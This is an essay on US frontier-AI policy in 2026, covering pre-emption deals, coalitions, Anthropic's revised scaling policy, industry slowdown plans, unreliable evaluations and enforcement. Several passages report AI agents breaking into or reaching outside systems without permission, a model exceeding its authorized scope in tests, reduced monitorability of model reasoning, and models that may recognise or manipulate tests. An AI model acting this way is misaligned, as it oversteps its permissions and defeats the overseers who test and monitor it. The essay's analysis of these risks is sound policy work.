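If an offer of pre-emption raises the chance to 50%, the expected protection rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. But if companies also bargain the federal law down to 6 units, the expected protection falls to 5, and safety advocates would have done better to refuse the deal. At these odds, the deal helps only if the federal law provides more than 7.6 units, almost twice as much as the state laws it replaces. The calculation leaves out the child safety laws that states would lose, and any stronger frontier laws they would have passed later.

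Later events contradicted part of Leicht's forecast. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a popular issue, and he doubted that warning shots would change that. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, and leaders of both parties had to respond. In June, a House draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws. By November, Trahan wanted to protect any state law stricter than the federal one, which was a better proposal for the safety advocates who had refused to trade away state laws in June. But they still had no federal law, and Leicht had also predicted that a bill with only Democratic support would be unlikely to become law.

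### A broad coalition and its safety clauses

Unions, parents' groups and opponents of data centers have members, money and experience that safety advocates lack. Joining them is risky because they care more about other issues than about safety.

Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, from April 2026, describes safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Its main example is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just released. The bill would ban new data centers until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and kept it from raising electricity prices. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe deepfakes and electricity costs.

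The bill never defines "safe". If it passed, everyone could see whether they were paying more for electricity, but a Congress eager to lift an unpopular ban could declare AI safe after passing almost any law. Legislators could therefore easily abandon the safety requirement without removing it from the text.

Transformer doesn't advise safety advocates to leave the coalition, because it considers strong technical legislation even less likely without a popular movement. It feared that the left might drop safety, but that hasn't happened so far. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September is mainly about superintelligence, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, drew on it for his own plan, according to Crowell & Moring. These proposals show that safety can rise on the populist agenda, but neither has reached a negotiation, so they don't show whether safety would survive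 one.

Encode offers a better test because bills it sponsored have reached a final decision. Students founded the group in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerized risk scores. It has since campaigned on deepfakes, discrimination and chatbots as well as catastrophic risk. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The governor vetoed it after heavy opposition from industry. A year later Encode and a group that campaigns on economic security were among the sponsors of SB 53, which passed without the shutdown requirement.

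A broad coalition can pass a narrow bill. The stricter clauses were dropped because the governor and the companies opposed them, not because Encode's partners traded them away to get something for children or workers. A coalition of safety specialists would have faced the same governor.

Coalitions have also found it easier to stop bills than to pass them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht explains that groups with nothing else in common could agree to defeat the moratorium because it threatened each group's favorite law. They would have had much more trouble agreeing on what to pass instead.

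Broad state bills have had mixed results. Connecticut's SB 5 became law even though CCIA asked the governor to veto it, but its provisions on catastrophic risk are thin, much as Leicht would predict. Fiefia's bill in Utah combined public safety plans for large developers with child protection plans for popular chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Including children's safety won the bill sympathy but did not overcome the White House's opposition. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

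A safety clause becomes law only if its bill passes with the clause still in it. Suppose a narrow bill has a 30% chance of passing, and its main safety clause has a 90% chance of surviving if the bill passes. The clause then has a 27% chance of becoming law. If a broad bill has a 50% chance of passing but the clause has only a 40% chance of surviving in it, the clause has a 20% chance of becoming law. The broad bill gives the clause a better chance only if the clause's chance of surviving is above 54%. Someone who also cares about chatbots would have reason to accept a lower chance for the clause, because the broad bill would cover chatbots too.

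Safety advocates can improve those odds by deciding in advance which clause they won't give up and getting their partners to promise to oppose the bill without it. Such a promise is unreliable unless the partners would lose something by breaking it. For example, a parents' group that depends on safety advocates for technical staff has a reason to keep its word.

### Popular measures first

Legislators could also start with measures that most voters like and use them to make stricter ones easier to pass. Researchers have studied this strategy mainly in climate policy.

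Economists have long recommended a price on carbon dioxide as the cheapest way to cut emissions. But a carbon price raises costs for existing companies right away, while many of the companies that would gain from it don't exist yet. In *Policy Sequencing Toward Decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner point out that California and the European Union mostly began with support for clean energy and priced carbon later. Germany, for instance, guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for twenty years. Companies that built solar panels and wind turbines learned to make them more cheaply. They and their employees then had a reason to lobby for stricter climate policy, which had also become cheaper.

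*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) uses Germany and California to study how early policies remove obstacles to later ones. It describes four kinds of obstacle: high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. By this reasoning, a government should choose its early policies partly for the obstacles they remove. A popular measure that removes none of them may be worth having, but it does not make a stricter policy easier to adopt.

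An early AI law could do most to strengthen institutions. If Congress required audits of companion chatbots, a federal agency would have to hire engineers, license auditors and learn how to get records out of companies. It could later use them to oversee frontier models. Auditing firms would also earn money from the rules and might lobby for more of them, as solar companies did. A law that only required chatbots to display a warning would not build this expertise or create an auditing industry.

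The comparison with climate policy fails in three important ways:

- Few companies would profit from strict limits on frontier models. A solar company sells more panels when carbon costs more, whereas a company that makes safer chatbots for children gains little when a regulator blocks a model that could design pathogens.
- Sequencing was slow. California required utilities to buy renewable power from 2002 and began to enforce its carbon market in 2013. A carbon price that comes ten years late still prevents later emissions, but a regulator who arrives after a company has published a dangerous model can't take the copies back.
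- Clean energy got cheaper with practice, so the same target became easier to meet. Safety testing may get cheaper too, but the models that companies have to test keep getting more capable, so the target moves.

Meckling and his co-authors also warn that early policies can create interest groups that defend subsidies long after the subsidies have stopped being useful. AI policy could similarly create an auditing industry that wants frequent, undemanding audits.

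Legislators might also pass the popular measure and stop there. In Leicht's view, most policies on jobs and child safety are easy to dodge and do nothing about frontier risk. Even popular bills can fail. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that when Schumer last led the Senate, bills on deceptive election ads, high-risk AI and personal data all failed despite support in both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the nine private forums at which Schumer had senators meet technology executives, because the public never heard the case for the bills. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away.

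Sequencing looks more promising within safety policy. Industry eventually accepted SB 53's disclosure rules. New York then required faster incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act would add independent audits and an emergency power to suspend a model. The later measures reuse definitions and procedures from earlier ones, so companies can't credibly call those parts unworkable. But the stricter measures also followed a series of frightening incidents, which may have won them more support than the earlier laws did.

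### Congress from June to November 2026

Members of Congress tried nearly all of these approaches in 2026.

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group immediately said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After industry, labor and civil society groups also objected, the sponsors narrowed their plan and, on July 23, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would pre-empt only state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Narrowing the subject helped them turn a draft into a bill, but by mid-November the bill had only 11 co-sponsors, drawn from both parties, in a House of 435 members.

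In September, the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, also negotiated over a narrow bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as help with biological weapons. This was close to the bargain Leicht had recommended, but with narrower pre-emption.

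The talks had stalled by September 29. On September 10 it seemed that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) soon reported disputes over how far the bill should go. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026), President Trump said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported Cruz saying that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that he was frustrated.

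The senators agreed that the bill should cover only catastrophes, but they still disagreed about what the government should be able to do to prevent one. They also had little time, because the Senate planned to meet for only three weeks before the election. Many Democrats were content to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. They would have had the same reason to wait with a broad bill.

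The House leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. Speaker Mike Johnson told companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called on Congress to act immediately. Later in September, Trump and the heads of leading companies signed a voluntary accord instead.

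On October 7 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an outline that was much broader than the Senate talks. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards for frontier models. No company could release such a model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The outline also covers protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions.

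Cantwell published principles without any legislative text, so she could avoid some difficult choices. Her outline doesn't deal with conflicting state laws. The Cato Institute, which favors a single national rule, regrets that omission in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. Cantwell also hasn't settled on penalties. A committee aide said the outline could become more than one bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She could then keep a broad program and still let the frontier bill and the children's bill pass separately, each as soon as it was ready.

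In the elections on November 3, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Six days later the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centers. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had described a measure on those costs as relatively toothless, and as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Nothing in the bill would help a later Congress test a frontier model, so in Pahle's terms it removes none of the obstacles. Supporters of popular measures can still point out that a bill addressing electricity costs won 73 votes, while no bill on catastrophic risk reached the Senate floor.

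### What the polls and turnout experiments show

Politicians in both parties now think voters care about AI. The evidence for this is good, but it does not show which AI issues voters care about.

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A respondent could mean that superintelligence is coming too soon, that her employer is replacing people, or that a data center is being built near her home. In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, about 80% of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. That question combines safety with data security, so supporters of a privacy law can cite the result as easily as supporters of a law on frontier AI.

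In the exit poll after the midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The measures are better evidence than the poll because they record what voters decided, not how voters explained their decisions. But they were about buildings that use land, water and electricity. Nobody has voted on a ballot measure about pathogens, so safety advocates can't assume that the 56% support them.

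People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Some campaigns changed people's minds by contacting them early, but the effect faded before election day. An advertisement about AI might likewise make people more worried for a week without changing how they vote.

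Turnout is easier to change, though not necessarily by choosing a better issue. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) sent different letters to randomly chosen households before a Michigan primary. About 30% of people who received no letter voted. A letter about civic duty raised turnout by less than two percentage points. A letter that used the threat of embarrassment, rather than an argument about policy, raised it by about eight. It listed the household's and the neighbors' voting records, with a promise to send an update after the election.

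None of these experiments tested messages about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines did, but they measured opinions, not votes. To find out whether warnings about catastrophe, jobs or children bring more people to the polls, researchers would need to send each message to a random group and then check public voting records. If about half the people normally vote, reliably detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes roughly 160,000 people per message. A campaign with several million dollars could pay for such a test. Until someone does, claims that one message wins more votes than another are mostly guesses.

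In early December, an advocacy group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

### The votes in January 2027

The new Democratic majorities can choose which bills to consider, but they can't pass laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 elections. It considers bills with support in both parties, such as those on children's online safety and chip exports, most likely to pass.

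Pre-emption is still the main obstacle to a deal on catastrophic risk. Many Democrats want a federal floor, and Trahan has rewritten the FRONTIER Act to provide one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She may therefore gain Democratic votes by giving up pre-emption, the one thing that could bring Republicans to the bill. That would be a good trade if recent incidents have made some Republicans willing to regulate without pre-emption, but otherwise it could leave the bill short of the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, but he has also called for a federal standard that deals with the "patchwork" of state laws.

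Democrats also have to choose between a broad law and several narrower ones. Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on national security, workers and consumers, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Each committee would have a reason to hold up a single broad law until its own part was finished. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special AI committee to bring the work together, but the incoming committee chairs were noncommittal.

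Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks Democrats might do well to find common ground with the framework that the White House published in March. That framework asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Someone who favors passing popular measures first could naturally start there, because Trump is less likely to veto something he asked for. But catastrophic risk isn't on that list, so Democrats would need a separate way to get a baseline past him.

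One way is to attach a frontier bill to a law that has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. A president can veto the defense bill too, but he would then have to justify delaying its provisions for soldiers and bases. In November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to that bill. A short set of rules on testing and reporting would fit into a defense bill far more easily than a program for children, workers and consumers. This favors drafting the frontier rules as a separate bill, even if Democrats intend to pass the rest too.

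A children's bill will probably be ready to pass before a frontier bill, and safety advocates have little reason to delay it. It would take few votes away from a frontier bill and could give a federal agency some of the engineers and auditors that a baseline requires. Advocates should object only if the sponsors win industry's support by overriding state laws on frontier models, because Congress would then be removing the states' protections before it had replaced them.

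## How a baseline can fail to be reached or to hold

Even if Congress passes a strong frontier AI bill, the country may not get the protection the bill describes. Companies may find it cheaper to break the rules than to fall behind a rival. Evaluators may not be able to tell whether a model is safe enough, and officials may have no way to stop a company that ignores them. The rules may also not cover the developer who causes the harm, or may address dangers that newer models have made outdated. Any of these five problems (competition, measurement, enforcement, coverage and speed) can keep a government from reaching its baseline or holding it.

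### Two developers and a penalty

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building frontier models, and each must decide whether to follow a safety rule that would slow it down. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

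If B complies, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by complying, because defecting lets it reach customers first. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by complying. So A defects whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, though each would get 3 if both complied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that any company that defects is certain to pay a penalty, P. Defecting then brings 4 − P if the other company complies and 2 − P if it defects, while complying brings 3 and 1. If P is above 1, complying is therefore the better choice whatever the other company does. If P is 1.5, for example, A gets 2.5 instead of 3 by defecting when B complies, and 0.5 instead of 1 when B defects. Once both companies see this, both comply and neither pays the penalty.

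The penalty has to be larger if companies might escape it. If a regulator catches only one defector in four, the penalty P must exceed 4, the most a company can gain from the whole race.

Heads of AI companies often say they would gladly slow down if their rivals did. If they mean it, the payoffs in the table are wrong for them. Suppose racing past a careful rival is worth only 2.5 to a company, because its managers fear an accident. Each company will then comply if it is confident that the other will, and defect if it isn't. Such companies need reliable information about each other more than they need fines. But one developer with the original payoffs is enough to make the others doubt that everyone will comply.

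### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise for a reason similar to the one in the table. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, had set capability levels and the safeguards each required. The policy had also included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but the third version dropped it. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

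The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for changing the company's promise. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It would be in the same position as the company in the table that complies alone and gets 1. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic changed its promise in anticipation.

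Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic points to a report from the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

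Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone on a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

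Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. That is probably the usual situation, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions of its promises are met.

People disagree about how much the old pledge was worth. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. But one participant in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic did build stronger safeguards to meet the old policy's requirements, so some outsiders went too far when they concluded, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that no AI company's safety commitments mean anything. Still, a promise can change a rival's behavior only if the rival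 believes it, and the next company to promise a pause will have more trouble convincing anyone.

### Slowing down together, or alone

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its own successors. He was also worried by incidents that year in which agents under test at several companies reached outside systems without permission. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

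Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling capable agents. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most if companies are willing to comply but don't trust one another, because the evaluators could tell each company whether the others are complying.

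Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to bring in evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk backed the plan too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would provide much less protection than slowing research, because a model that no customer can use may still escape from its developer or help build a more dangerous one.

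Others doubt that the industry should be in charge at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. An agreement that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader well. But the leader also has the most to lose by slowing down alone, as Anthropic has since done.

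On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that pretraining moved from November to January and that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

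OpenAI has also stopped work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, Axios reported. In September it again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

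These decisions suggest that the numbers in the table are too pessimistic for at least two companies. A developer whose model attacks someone faces lawsuits and angry customers, and one with a good safety record may find it easier to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a safety practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also argues that a leading company pushes its rivals to move faster as well as more safely.

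OpenAI's pauses came after incidents and worrying test results, so they are better evidence that a company will react to problems than that it will stop in time to prevent them. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of prevention because it was a precaution. But no rule required any of these decisions, and a company that waited six weeks this winter can decide not to wait next summer. Rivals can't rely on voluntary restraint, and neither can a government that has to guarantee a minimum.

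### When tests disagree

A government can't certify that a model is below a threshold if its tests don't give a clear answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a law required special safeguards above a threshold that lay between the lowest and highest of those figures. The company could cite one result and the regulator another, and a judge would have no good reason to prefer either.

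Evaluators may also be losing one way to check a result. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and people can read it for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that observers have more trouble telling what the model is doing. This would make it harder to catch a model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and gives this as a reason it can't guarantee that it will always be able to rule out sabotage by its own models.

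Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in the risk that its models could help someone make biological weapons. The models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because knowing the right answers is different from making a weapon in a laboratory.

An unreliable test can prevent harm and still fail to secure a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. The 74 models that pass include two dangerous ones, so the share of dangerous models falls from 10% to 2.7%. If the baseline allows no more than 1%, the test would have to catch about 93% of dangerous models instead of 80%. Regulators would also need to know that it did, which is difficult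 when they have seen so few dangerous models.

One remedy is to make the developer prove that a model is safe, so that an unclear result counts against release. Anthropic did something similar when it added stricter safeguards to a model because it could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. This works well if the safeguards impose little burden. But if an unclear result blocks release, the 18 safe models in the example stay off the market along with the 8 dangerous ones, and companies will press the regulator to accept an easier test.

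Evaluators inside the companies could also help, because they can see how a model behaved during months of training instead of a few days of testing. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks companies give less access than they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A law could require full access and punish evaluators who leak, but more access won't help much if nobody knows which measurements to trust.

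### A voluntary accord and a power to fine

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

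This is a sensible way to run a company, and it may catch mistakes that nobody wanted to make. But the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the two-developer example, the only penalty for breaking it would be embarrassment.

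Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, which nobody can do with a promise under the accord. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model.

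Whether that is enough depends on what a company gains by not complying. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and would lose $2 billion in sales by delaying a model to make it safer. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so the company would do better to release the model and pay. If Europe provides a fifth of its revenue and the Commission also keeps it out of that market for three months, the company loses another $2.5 billion, for a total of $4 billion. It would then comply if it thought the chance of facing both penalties was greater than 50%. The power to withdraw a model may therefore matter more than the fine.

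These powers have limits. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. The Commission also can't stop a company from using a model in its own offices in California, possibly to help build its next model.

American law has more force than the accord suggests. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, and people who suffer harm can already sue. In November, Amodei argued that complying with a new federal law should not protect companies from such suits. Lawsuits are a useful deterrent for harms that a company can pay for. But the victims of a pandemic might not live to sue, and the damage could far exceed what any developer owns, so the company responsible would bear only part of the loss.

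Audits can also miss important documents. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The company and the law define catastrophic risk differently, which is an innocent reason to have two documents. But an auditor who reads only the SB 53 framework could approve it without learning how the company makes its decisions. The law should let auditors see both documents and require the company to explain any difference that affects a release.

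### Developers outside the rules

The six companies that signed the accord are all American, but a model built elsewhere can do as much damage in the United States. So can an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A company that gives its model away may also earn too little to be subject to the main duties of laws such as SB 53.

The lag between open and closed models limits how much delay a rule for closed models can provide. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a broader index, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the two estimates don't show by themselves that the gap has shrunk. Models that score equally well on a benchmark can also differ a great deal in practical use.

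If open models trail closed ones by three months, a law that holds back a closed model for four months can keep its abilities from a determined criminal for only three, because he can then download an open model that is about as capable. The delay only postpones the danger unless governments use it to reduce the risk, such as by finding and repairing weaknesses in computer systems or telling companies that sell DNA which orders to refuse.

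Slowing the leading developers might slow the others too. Some developers train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation, so they have less to copy when the leaders hold back. Amodei wants to stop unauthorized distillation and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such measures would probably lengthen the time other developers need to catch up.

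The AI Act does better than the accord on coverage. It applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, and its rules on systemic risk include open models. But if the Commission orders a developer to withdraw an open model, the copies on other people's computers will keep working.

Closing the gap between countries requires an agreement between governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance. Export controls make that accusation easier to believe. Amodei would keep them while seeking cooperation on safety, but China has less reason to accept limits on its models from a country that is trying to deny it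 chips.

The two governments have at least agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could help them contain an accident and stop either from mistaking one for an attack. But it doesn't require companies in either country to do anything before releasing a model.

### Rules for last year's models

AI can advance faster than the rules meant to govern it. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic's own policy shows that even a company can struggle to keep up. When Anthropic wrote the first version in September 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window. By February 2026, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined because it could not foresee what they would need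 to cover.

Testing also takes time. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with biological work, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A regulator who waited for the results would be judging an older model than the one on sale.

A law can be even slower. The SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one. If progress reached that speed when the act passed, AI would advance by the equivalent of three years at the earlier pace before the rules took effect.

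Congress could let an agency update the technical rules, as it does for aircraft, instead of passing a new law for each new danger. But an agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its own policy. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it also doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Its latest update is dated May 26, only three months after it had rewritten the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some of these changes may well have been improvements. For a baseline to survive such revisions, the law would have to fix the level of protection and let the agency change only how it is achieved.

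Amodei has also proposed slowing AI development with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

How much a waiting period slows development depends heavily on its length. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and can't start the next until it is allowed to use the last. Without a wait, it builds about four models a year. A 14-day wait reduces that to about three and a half, and a 90-day wait reduces it to about two. The real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. The shorter wait gives evaluators two weeks to find a serious fault before the company uses the model to build its successor, but it does little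 to help legislators catch up.

Rules can also last longer if they state a goal instead of listing safeguards. Anthropic's policy now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe, and leaves them free to choose the evidence. Such a rule could still apply to a model that works in a way nobody expected. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Judging whether a company's argument is strong enough may take months and a staff of experts, while an official can check in an afternoon whether the company has installed a required safeguard.

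## What follows if the baseline is out of reach

The most serious objection to strict priority is that it could postpone the wider aims indefinitely. If rivalry between companies, unreliable tests or slow laws keep the risk of catastrophe above the threshold for decades, a government that waits to reach the baseline will do nothing for the student or the clerk until then.

The philosopher John Rawls dealt with the same problem when he ranked his principles of justice, putting equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, above economic gains. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that a strict ranking works only if the first principle requires something definite that people can achieve. Otherwise the later principles never apply. Maximizing happiness would be a bad first principle, because there is always more happiness to pursue, and anything ranked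 below it would matter only when two options produced equal happiness.

The goal of making a catastrophe as unlikely as possible would fail in the same way, and a threshold is an improvement only if officials can reach it.

### A tenth of a percentage point

The government in the earlier example set its threshold at a 1% chance of catastrophe in a decade, and its inspectors cut the chance from 2.0% to 1.5%. Suppose it then finds that it can't get the chance below 1.4%. It can spend all its remaining capacity on that last tenth of a percentage point, or on chatbot limits and help for displaced workers, which bring a social gain W.

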